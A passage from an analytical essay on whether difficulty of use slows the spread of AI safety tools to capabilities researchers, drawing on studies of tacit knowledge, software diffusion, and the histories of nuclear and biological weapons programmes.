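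Stickiness also depends on how many people want the information. Von Hippel reasoned that the more often a piece of information has to move, the more it pays to make it easier to move. Suppose that writing a guide or a simpler interface takes *F* hours and cuts the time each new user needs from *s* hours to *t*. With *n* new users, the work pays for itself when

*n* > *F*/(*s* − *t*)

If a tool takes 200 hours to learn, an interface that takes 300 hours to write and cuts the learning time to 20 saves more time than it took to write by the second user. It may still not get written, because the author does all the work and other people get most of the benefit. Inside a company, the employer provides the author's time but also benefits from the time its other employees save.

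Some ideas fail to spread within a company but turn up at its competitors, which stickiness alone doesn't explain. The usual example is the graphical user interface, which researchers at Xerox developed but from which Apple and later Microsoft made most of the money. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Knowledge and Organization*, attributed this pattern to people's daily work. People who do the same kind of work share the tacit knowledge that makes new explicit knowledge usable, even if they have never met. Colleagues who do different work may not understand each other. In their phrase, knowledge "runs on rails laid by practice". The interface travelled easily to Apple because researchers there were doing much the same work as those at Xerox.

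Their evidence is mostly well-known stories and other people's fieldwork, and a story about Xerox could support several theories. But their account fits what von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, wrote about engineers who need know-how that their own company lacks. They typically can't find it in publications, because much of it is specialised and unpublished, and developing it themselves is slow. So they have a strong incentive to ask other specialists, and the people most likely to know are engineers at competing firms that make similar products.

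If Brown and Duguid are right, a safety tool will spread to people whose daily work resembles that of its existing users. For interpretability and evaluation tools, those people include capabilities teams.

### How skill becomes a product

Skills that once required an apprenticeship can later be built into a machine. Michael Aaron Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of particle accelerators. Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley developed the cyclotron, an early accelerator, and published many papers about it, yet the first people to build cyclotrons elsewhere often found they needed one of Lawrence's students. Even Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure that the cyclotron at the Carnegie Institution in Washington would work. Today a company can buy a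 synchrotron, a more advanced accelerator, for making computer chips.

The other example is the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which makes many copies of a piece of DNA by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Kary Mullis had the idea in 1983. At first a laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands", the one person there who could get the reaction to work. By 1987 laboratories could buy a machine that automated the heating and cooling. A technician now needs training on that machine but doesn't need to have studied with Mullis.

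Dennis calls this *black-boxing*. The manufacturer's engineers still need the skill, but users don't. Dennis tells both stories briefly, as background to an essay on nuclear weapons, and they don't show how often black-boxing happens. Some skills have gone decades without being black-boxed, including the judgement of experienced nuclear weapons designers.

While PCR depended on people with unusual manual skill, a laboratory had to find such a person and persuade them to come. Once a machine could do the work, the laboratory only had to buy one. The skilled people then lost any control they had over who used the technique, because a manufacturer wants as many customers as possible.

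Black-boxing a piece of software usually takes far fewer resources, since its author can give away as many copies as people want. The missing knowledge is also easier to recover. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026), on the automatic reproduction of research papers, sorts the decisions that a paper leaves out by where a reader could find them. Some are in the code of related papers, for example when researchers reused a component without mentioning it. Others become clear only when someone runs the code, as when they check the training logs to judge whether a program works properly. The rest are conventions, such as standard ways of preparing data, which a reader can infer by comparing many people's programs. A capabilities researcher can download and take apart any safety tool whose code is public, which a physicist in 1971 could not do with a working TEA laser. However, the classification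 doesn't show how often researchers succeed in recovering the missing knowledge.

### Measured rates of spread

Companies have strong reasons to keep their research from rivals, so how quickly rivals learn about it is useful evidence about how techniques spread. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year of its development.

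In *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*, Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen (2021) asked similar questions of small and medium-sized firms in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Of the 423 firms they analysed, 65% said important research decisions had leaked to competitors, and 46% said someone had imitated their products or processes in the previous ten years. Decisions took about 15 months to leak on average, and imitations appeared about 19 months after the original reached the market.

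The internet hardly seems to have changed the first figure, but only 82 firms answered the question about the speed of leaks, and people who tested the question beforehand had found it difficult. The answers are also managers' estimates of what their competitors knew. The results on whether leaks happened at all are firmer, and one of them is similar to the TEA laser case. Each additional outside consultant working on a firm's premises was associated with a rise of about two percentage points in the chance of a leak. Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen suggest that consultants learn about projects early and may pass on what they know to other clients.

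Learning about a decision is much easier than learning a skill. Knowing that a competitor is working on a new drug doesn't enable anyone to make it. In the Flemish data, a leak raised the chance of imitation by about 17 percentage points, so it helped imitators but was far from sufficient. Published science also takes time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measured the most common delay between a scientific paper and the later papers that cite it. This delay averaged three years both between universities and between universities and firms, and 3.3 years between firms. For the same firms' technology, it was 4.8 years. Writing and publishing the later paper takes time, so people must have learned of the work somewhat sooner than these figures suggest.

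In early biotechnology, the skill itself was scarce. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed how to move genes from one organism to another, and for years few people could use the new methods well. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied how those people affected the industry. They identified "star" scientists who by 1990 had either reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting such discoveries. According to NBER's *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*, there were 327 of them. The researchers collected the stars' articles by hand, recorded where each author worked, and compared the locations with data on every firm that had entered biotechnology in the United States.

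In *Intellectual Human Capital and the Birth of U.S. Biotechnology Enterprises* (1998), Zucker, Darby and Brewer found that firms tended to start using biotechnology when and where star scientists were active, even after accounting for the presence of leading universities and federal research funding. This is a correlation, and a region may attract both scientists and companies for unmeasured reasons. But a related working paper, *Virtuous Circles of Productivity*, describes how the connection worked. In the early years, stars guarded their ideas and mostly collaborated within their own institutions, which slowed the spread to other scientists. Companies got the skill by having their own scientists work with the stars at the laboratory bench. The stars' knowledge stayed exceptionally valuable for some 10 to 15 years.

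Difficulty slowed the spread of these methods for longer than it slowed the spread of the laser, but it did not keep industry out. Because the skill was rare, it was worth a great deal of money, and firms went to the people who had it. An AI company that badly wanted a skill held by a few safety researchers could likewise offer them jobs.

### Evidence from software

An algorithm is easier to write down than the manual skill of glueing and machining. In *Innovation adoption*, Zhai, Ding and Zhang (2021) traced the spread of seven widely used algorithms for analysing text and other data, including word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers. They counted scientists as adopters if they cited the original paper or a paper that cited it. By this measure, one algorithm had almost half a million adopters. They compared spread between co-authors with what they called broadcasting, where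 people get the idea directly from publications or lectures. The two had similar influence overall. Broadcasting was stronger at first, but spread between co-authors gradually matched or overtook it.

This is nearly the reverse of the TEA laser, where published articles told people that the laser existed but only contact enabled them to build one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a scientist can cite an algorithm without being able to use it, and because Zhai and colleagues chose algorithms that had already become popular. Still, a good paper on an algorithm probably contains much more of what a user needs than the early laser papers did. Zhai and colleagues also mention an older study of spreadsheet programs, covering more than 500 employees of 18 large companies. Mass communication was crucial there too in first making people aware of the software. Holding back publicity, as Kees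 and Janus suggested, might therefore delay a tool's spread more than leaving it awkward to use.

Difficulty can keep people away from software for a long time, but they may be the people it was made for. *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (Whitten and Tygar, 1999) showed this with PGP, an email encryption program meant to let ordinary people keep their email private. The version tested, 5.0, had an attractive graphical interface. Twelve experienced email users who were new to encryption played the part of a political campaign volunteer and had 90 minutes to send a secret message to the rest of the team. Most failed to sign and encrypt it correctly. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and seven encrypted it with their own public key instead of the recipients' keys.

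The study shows that a polished interface may leave the main difficulty in place. The participants could find the buttons, but many didn't understand how public and private keys work. People with a technical background and a strong reason for secrecy could learn the program, whatever they wanted to hide. In the adoption model's terms, PGP's difficulty favored skilled and motivated people, and most of its intended users weren't skilled or motivated enough. The study tested only twelve people in a laboratory and did not measure adoption, so it can't show how many would have learned PGP at home with more time.

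Encryption reached ordinary people when they no longer had to understand it. In 2016 WhatsApp, which then had about a billion users, finished turning on end-to-end encryption for all of them. The application created and exchanged the keys itself, and most users probably didn't notice the change.

Firesheep, a Firefox extension that the programmer Eric Butler released in October 2010, made a technique used mostly by specialists easy for other people to use. At the time, many websites encrypted a user's password but not the pages that followed. Someone on the same open wireless network could copy the small file that showed the user was logged in, and use the account. Security researchers had known this for years and had released tools that did it, but these required some technical knowledge. Firesheep listed vulnerable people on the network and let its user enter an account with a double click.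 People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day.

Download counts don't show how many people broke into an account, and many downloaders were surely curious or testing their own security. Butler wanted to embarrass websites into encrypting everything, and within a few months Facebook offered full encryption as an option. The technique was no more powerful than before, but it took only one programmer to remove the difficulty that had kept the general public from using it for years.

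### How long difficulty lasted

These cases allow a rough comparison. The starting points differ, and the dates are approximate.

| Technique | How long it stayed difficult | What ended the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| TEA laser | About 2 years from the announcement to commercial models | Visits and staff moves, then products |
| Moving genes between organisms | 10 to 15 years | Scientists working with firms, as the skill slowly became common |
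| PCR | About 4 years | A machine |
| Taking over accounts on open wireless networks | About 3 years from the first ready-made tools | A simple interface |
| Encrypting personal messages | About 25 years from the first version of PGP | Encryption built into a popular application |

The longest delay in the table affected ordinary people who would have liked some privacy but had little reason to study cryptography. Professionals who badly wanted a technique usually acquired it much sooner. Companies that wanted biotechnology didn't have to wait 10 or 15 years for the skill to become common, because they could work with the people who already had it. Capabilities researchers are much more like these companies, or the physicists who wanted a TEA laser, than like the volunteers who struggled with PGP.

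In the earlier worked example, the hard version of a tool had to go about two years without capabilities users to catch up with the easy one. The laser stayed difficult to build for about that long overall, but individual laboratories learned to build it sooner by visiting someone who already had. A safety tool with public code should be even easier for a skilled outsider to learn.

An important bias in this evidence is that researchers study lasers, PCR and popular algorithms because they spread, while hardly anyone writes the history of a program that outsiders looked at once and forgot. Some safety tools may well have stayed with their intended users because outsiders forgot them in this way. But outsiders are most likely to forget a tool that offers them little, and such a tool would do little to speed up capabilities work even if it were easy to use.

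## Case studies of nuclear weapons programmes

Governments without the atomic bomb were never likely to forget about it. Several wanted one badly enough to spend years and large sums of money on it, while the countries that knew how to build one tried hard to keep that knowledge secret. The histories of these programmes show how far difficulty holds back people who are determined to learn.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) used these histories to challenge the common belief that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi, the sociologists whose definitions of tacit and explicit knowledge Carrigan borrowed, argued that countries with detailed documents from an earlier programme still had to redo much of its work. American weapons designers also said in interviews that they relied on judgement they could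 not write down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense, because getting them back would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

### Copying a design that worked

The physicists who built the first bomb badly underestimated the job. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, where the study also appears, writes that Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1942 that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of this growth came from one large task that the laboratory could have left to others, but most of it came from practical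 engineering that was much harder than the physicists had expected.

The Soviet Union tried to skip this work. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come to Los Alamos with a British group, was spying for the Soviets. In June 1945 he gave them a detailed description and diagram of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, was already working on his own design but decided that a copy would be safer. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to develop the original.

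Nobody on the Soviet team had worked at Los Alamos. According to Khariton, they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. When he requested 70 people to staff the new design laboratory, officials asked why he needed so many, and he eventually needed many times that number. The documents did help, because the team knew which approaches had worked and didn't have to pursue as many at once as the Americans had.

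Britain had information and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, these scientists helped write a manual from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because his spying had helped him remember the details. The British hoped the manual would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but it mostly didn't. They knew what the finished parts should be like but often didn't know how they had been made, because twenty people could not have worked on everything. An early plan for a British atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The team also changed the design it had meant to copy.

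MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the dates of the programmes.

| Programme | Time to first test | Contact with earlier designers | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 4 years | No | Yes |
| Britain | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
| France | 5 years | No | No |
| China | About 9 years | No | No |

Britain was no quicker than the Soviet Union, though it should have been if personal contact mattered as much here as it did for the TEA laser. Stalin gave the bomb top priority, while British organisations outside the programme were reluctant to release skilled staff for it. France had neither a design to copy nor a designer to ask, yet it took no longer than Britain. Money and urgency seem to have mattered at least as much as access to knowledge.

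All of these countries also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, the scarce material needed for a nuclear explosion. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that this makes it impossible to tell how long the design work alone would have taken, so the table can't be used to estimate how much delay missing skill causes. It does show that having a good set of documents did not make the work quick.

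China's programme shows that experts can withhold tacit knowledge even from people in the same building. The Soviet Union sent experts to help the Chinese, including two weapons designers whom their hosts remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The designers shredded their papers before leaving in 1960, but not well enough to stop the Chinese from reading them.

### Livermore, Pakistan and Libya

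In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written down, and they could draw on the national stock of nuclear material, so neither secrecy nor a shortage of material explains the laboratory's early failures. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, both failed, and the first explosion was so weak that it left its own tower standing. A test in 1954 was also a disappointment, and the laboratory had its first success in March 1955.

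Dennis treats Livermore as an excellent example of how hard it is to build a weapon even with full access to classified information. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Livermore's designers chose to try something new rather than copy Los Alamos, and documents about the old designs could answer only some of their questions. Staff at the two laboratories also disliked each other, which made it harder to get help in person.

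MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that, as far as they could tell, every other country's first test had worked, even where the country had no access to experienced designers, which was awkward for their argument. North Korea's first test, in 2006, was later an exception. It essentially fizzled, according to Hymans (2012) in *Botching the Bomb*. In most of these cases, then, programmes that lacked skill seem to have needed more time and staff, but not to have failed.

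Pakistan reportedly had an even better start than the Soviet Union. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb. The Pakistanis still took several years to master the design, and one official reportedly remarked that having a cookbook doesn't mean you can "make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that the design and uranium together did little to speed up Pakistan's programme. That would make Pakistan an unusually good test of how much documents help without skill, but the programme was secret and most of the evidence is what officials told reporters.

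Libya bought equipment from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. Hymans writes that Libya bought every item in Khan's catalogue and, in the words of a 2005 American government report, could not "put them together and make them work". Inspectors who visited after Libya gave up the project in 2003 found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used a complete weapons factory even if Khan had delivered one, because Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill. Of all these cases, Libya comes closest to supporting the hopeful claim that difficulty will keep safety tools out of capabilities work, because it had the money and the equipment but never built a weapon because the work was too difficult.

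### What the designers could not write down

By the late 1980s American designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the knowledge written into these programs hadn't replaced personal skill. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, and a prediction within 25% of the measured result counted as pretty good. Designers still had to know which parts of a program to trust. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic".

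Much of the work consisted of small decisions. When a component arrived with a nick or a scratch, the factory reported it to the laboratory, and a designer decided whether it mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

New designers learned by working beside experienced ones. According to the interviews, they took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Dennis also says full training took about ten years. The United States had thousands of warheads but very few designers at this level. Dennis puts the number at about 50 even at the height of the Cold War. One interviewee estimated that there were about 50 good designers in the late 1980s and 80 at the peak, around 1976. Another put the late-1980s total at about 70.

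The designers had a reason to stress their own judgement. Their laboratories were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and the need for judgement that only testing can train was a good argument for more testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi took this possible bias seriously, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs, did not deny it either.

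A more important limitation is that most of these people had worked on advanced weapons, which were designed with so little margin that small errors could ruin them. Simpler designs are more forgiving, so a country can build its first bomb with people who have much less training than a ten-year apprenticeship provides. The same is true of research tools. Janus needed months to learn to steer GPT-3 well, but a company that wanted only one useful result from Loom might get it with a mediocre operator.

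Groups that rely on unwritten skill also risk losing it. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in nuclear testing that lasted three years. Some senior staff left during the pause, and those who stayed came to rely more on their computer programs. One designer recalled that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons. An AI safety community that left its methods unwritten to keep them from others would risk losing them whenever a few skilled people changed jobs.

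Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, builds on the idea of uninvention by treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its institutions and changing what nuclear weapons mean to people. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has replied to the original uninvention argument, saying that the skill was spread over many specialisms and changed instead of vanishing. If Sims is right, a country doesn't lose its ability to make weapons just because a few dozen designers retire, and an outsider can look for the missing skill among specialists in many neighbouring fields, who each have some of it.

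MacKenzie and Spinardi qualified their own argument. They pointed out that the civilian nuclear power industry teaches people many of the relevant skills. They also thought that knowing a nuclear weapon can be built makes building one easier, much as a child who has seen an older sister ride a bicycle is less likely to give up after falling off. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

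### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory tested how much a few capable outsiders could work out from public information, to learn whether another country could design a credible nuclear weapon without secret help. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and American analysts had begun to worry about an "Nth country", meaning any further state that might follow.

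In spring 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory gave the job of designing a nuclear weapon to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the Nuclear Museum, they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could read anything in the open literature and get unclassified help with computing, but had to avoid classified information.

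The laboratory also controlled contact with people who knew the answer. The physicists and the committee supervising them could communicate only in writing, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, because the managers feared that an expert would give something away with a raised eyebrow or a look of surprise. This prevented the kind of personal contact through which every laboratory in Collins's study had learned to build its laser.

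Livermore had expected the experiment to last a year, but it lasted three and took about three person-years of work. It ran over partly because the physicists chose the harder of the two known types of bomb, which they found more challenging and "hence appealing". They thought they could have finished the easier type much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers called the harder type a logical choice for a scientist, but noted that a government might care more about quick results. The physicists finished a final draft in December 1966, then toured government agencies and laboratories with a briefing in the style of the television news.

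The postdocs had not built anything, so somebody had to judge the design on paper. Decades later, Dobson recalled that after their last presentation James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) made the experiment widely known as proof that three postdocs with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atomic bomb.

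The historian Alex Wellerstein thought this went well beyond the evidence. The government had deleted most of the official report before releasing it, and Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found nothing in the rest to show that anyone but the physicists expected the bomb to work as planned. Livermore's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures, and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the predicted power of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the bomb would have been fairly weak, if it had exploded at all, but called this a hunch. He also pointed out that the physicists only had to design the bomb on paper, and never had to produce the material, make the parts, or assemble them without killing themselves.

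The 2025 release included a second report, about the briefings, which officials had redacted even more heavily than the first. In it, Frank told his audience that two facts were not secret: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. This answers part of Wellerstein's doubt, because it shows that the laboratory did regard the design as a success, but the technical reasons remain secret. The report also qualifies the title of Stober's article. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

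Frank held some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's views a generation before they published them. He thought stolen blueprints might convey basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding. Yet the experiment shows that able people can develop a good deal of understanding on their own. Dobson and Selden had no mentor, and the supervisors made sure nobody guided them even by accident.

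### Whether the barrier has already gone

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued that technical difficulty is no longer a barrier even to making the material for a nuclear weapon. He studied the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that countries use to enrich uranium. He concluded that nearly every state can now build the basic 1960s version without foreign help or parts that other countries could refuse to export.

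MIT News' *3 Questions* reports that Kemp's team examined 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from almost a dozen countries. The technology had once been a real barrier, but that barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The basic machine had stayed the same while states in general became more capable. Because governments could no longer rely on controlling the technology, Kemp wanted them to pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

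Countries became slower at building nuclear weapons even though the technology became easier. Hymans, a political scientist, counted seven countries that began a dedicated weapons project before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that began one after 1970, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved.

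Hymans blamed management for the slowdown. He rejected the idea that treaties and export controls were the main cause, because the slowdown began at least 20 years before governments enforced them seriously. Many of the later projects belonged to governments that bullied their scientists. In Iraq in 1987, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law asked the leader of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought two years but was afraid to say so and answered one. The son-in-law gave him 45 days, and a costly part cracked in its first trial.

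Iraq also shows how hard it is to separate bad management from missing skill. It bought a lot of advanced equipment and collected the open literature thoroughly, but had no bomb by 1991. To MacKenzie and Spinardi, this suggests that people need tacit knowledge to use the equipment they buy. Hymans thinks a motivated professional team could probably have built a bomb with the same equipment within a couple of years. Both may be right, because people acquire tacit knowledge by trying things and admitting what went wrong, which is hard to do under a boss who punishes failure.

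Kemp partly agrees with this, despite the contrast in their numbers. He told MIT News that one hard part remains for states, knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, lacked this ability. On this reading, the technology was no longer a barrier for competent organisations but could still stop badly run ones. Companies that train large language models already run research and development programmes as their business, so this is the kind of difficulty least likely to hinder them.

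Successful countries mostly trained their own skilled people. Carrigan found that they almost never recruited foreigners for significant parts of a programme, and that they often sent their scientists abroad early on, in many cases to civilian laboratories. For example, the heads of five South African laboratories had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. Their hosts taught peaceful nuclear technology, but most of what the visitors learned was also useful for weapons. Similarly, someone who learns interpretability on a safety fellowship and then takes a job improving models would bring that skill with them, without anyone having to leak or steal anything.

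Dennis concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Dennis called this a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, and valued it because it gives diplomats and analysts time to act. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared tacit knowledge to friction in a physical system, and hoped it would slow a country down long enough for other countries to detect its programme. In both arguments, the delay is useful because somebody is watching and ready to intervene. A safety researcher who releases a difficult tool usually has no way of knowing who is learning to use it.

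### Differences between weapons and software

Research software lacks most of the features that made these programmes slow. The largest obstacle was producing the nuclear material. The workforce building the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. Capabilities researchers need scarce computer chips, but they already have them for their own work, often far more than safety researchers have.

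Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. The Soviet team had a drawing of the bomb and needed four years to build a very close copy. Someone who downloads TransformerLens gets an exact copy. Wellerstein's caution that a design is not a weapon therefore gives little reassurance about software, because a complete written description of a program is the program. The user may still lack the skill to operate it.

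Mistakes with software also waste less time and are easier to investigate. Livermore took two years to get from its first failed test to its first success. A person who misuses a software library often gets an error message within seconds and can try again dozens of times in an afternoon. Weapons designers also told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they could not put instruments where they most wanted measurements, because doing so would stop the weapon from working. Researchers who study an open language model can take measurements anywhere inside it without stopping it from working. If people learn tacit skills mainly through trial and error, they should learn them much faster under these conditions.

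A bomb test usually makes clear whether the bomb worked, but an explanation of what part of a neural network does can be convincing and wrong. Learning to tell good explanations from bad ones may take long practice, even when each attempt takes few resources. This may slow capabilities researchers, but it is probably a bigger problem for safety researchers, who need the explanation to be true. A capabilities researcher can change the model based on a doubtful explanation, run the usual tests, and keep the change if the scores go up.

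The delays in the histories of nuclear programmes came from secrecy, guards and, later, export controls, as well as from the difficulty of the work. A safety tool with public code is protected only by being hard to use, which is another reason to expect a shorter delay.

The Nth Country physicists are the best guide to who would overcome the difficulty of using a safety tool. They were new to weapons but had strong training in physics, and they could recognise what mattered in a large public literature. Skills from a related field helped the first bomb builders in a similar way. Dennis points out that many American physicists of the 1930s had grown up with amateur radio, which taught them to solder, find faults and read circuit diagrams. Capabilities researchers are even better prepared to use safety tools than these physicists were to build a bomb, because they share most of their training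 with safety researchers. The Nth Country team took about three person-years to design a bomb. An AI company with hundreds of researchers could spare that much time for a tool it really wanted, and few safety tools are likely to be that hard to use.

Libya is the better comparison for an organisation with money but no technical staff. Such an organisation might well find a safety tool too hard to use, but it would also be unable to do much capabilities work.

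## Case studies of biological weapons programmes

Biological weapons programmes are better evidence than nuclear ones of how much a lack of skill delays weapons development. Nuclear programmes also have to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, so it's impossible to tell from their histories how much of the delay came from missing skill. Most of what a biological programme needs has medical or industrial uses as well, so governments can't restrict it as tightly. The biological programmes that researchers have been able to study mostly achieved little, even with plenty of money, although American officials have often said since the 1980s that the wide use of these materials makes such weapons easy to produce.

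Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argued that a programme could gather the right information and expertise and still fail, because results also depended on how it organised and managed its people. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same title, after more than a decade of research that included two years in Kazakhstan. She and Kathleen Vogel interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers, and she also used archives and the published record.

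### Five programmes

The book compares the American and Soviet programmes with three smaller ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway. The costs below come from different decades and very different economies, so comparisons between them are only rough.

| Programme | Length | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
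| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Several types of weapon, but none of the genetically engineered ones it wanted in its last two decades |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | 20 years | More than $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | More than $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
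| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | $10 million | No working weapon |

In a roundtable on the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said she counted a programme as successful if it produced a working weapon that could cause mass casualties. By this standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the other three failed. Money explains little of the difference between the two successful programmes. By the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, although the Soviets had started 20 years earlier.

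Weapons scientists did not always realise how hard their work was. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalled asking a former Soviet scientist whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the work step by step, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would have to know or another specialist it would need. By the end he had changed his mind. Former American weapons scientists did the same. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had a strong view and may have nudged them, but experts tend to forget what they once had to learn, so someone who has used a research tool for years may misjudge how hard it is for a newcomer.

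### Teams and secrecy

In the 1970s the Soviet Union set up a new weapons institute and staffed it with accomplished virologists from a nearby university. The virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced people from another institute trained them. The American programme had started with nobody to learn from, and its former scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

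Much of what these people learned was held by the team as a whole. A weapons programme needs specialists from many fields, each of whom understands only part of the work. They learn how their parts fit together, whom to ask about a problem, and how far to trust a colleague's result. If half the team leaves, the rest may no longer be able to do the same work, even though each of them knows as much as before.

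Teams could not pass this knowledge to each other through documents. In one case that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described to Hear This Idea, a Soviet institute received about 400 pages of instructions from the institute that had developed a weapon. The receiving institute's staff tried to reproduce it for two years without success. The original developers then came to help, and the work took another three years. The result still differed from the original, because the two teams had to adapt the process to a new place.

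Secrecy made this kind of learning much harder. The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, bans these weapons. It has no system of inspections, but it led the remaining programmes to operate in secret. To avoid discovery, the Soviet leadership divided the work among institutes and limited contact between them. A scientist who was stuck often didn't know that someone elsewhere had already solved the problem, and couldn't have asked for help even if they had known.

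Restricting communication between groups can greatly reduce their chance of solving a problem. Suppose a programme has 20 groups, and each has an independent 10% chance of knowing the answer to another group's problem. A group that can ask all 19 others has an 86% chance of finding the answer, while a group that may ask only one has a 10% chance. The problem is equally difficult in both cases, and the groups collectively know just as much.

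Secrecy also affected hiring, because leaders who feared informers wanted loyal staff. Iraq began with some competent scientists but replaced them with people loyal to the government. In South Africa, a dentist at one point ran one of the facilities. Scientists in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and in Aum Shinrikyo faced punishment for failure, and some faked results to avoid it. Aum Shinrikyo also moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security and lost some of its skill by doing so.

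The American programme had far fewer of these problems. Its scientists could talk to colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries, as Kavita Berger pointed out in her review of the book (*Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons*, Arms Control Association, 2015). But about a dozen agencies had a say in the programme, it was reorganised several times, and the military could not agree on its purpose. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought it also lacked someone who could explain the scientists' work to political and military leaders and keep their support. In South Africa, by contrast, the programme's director had almost complete freedom and used it to enrich himself.

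These causes are separate from the difficulty of the work. Faked results and a corrupt director would harm an easy project too. But secrecy does more damage when the work is hard to learn, because people then depend more on one another than they would if they could learn it from a manual.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

*Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* (Jonathan Tucker, 2011) divides tacit knowledge into two types. Personal tacit knowledge belongs to an individual, who can pass it on to an apprentice. Communal tacit knowledge exists only in a team of specialists, so moving it means rebuilding much of the team elsewhere.

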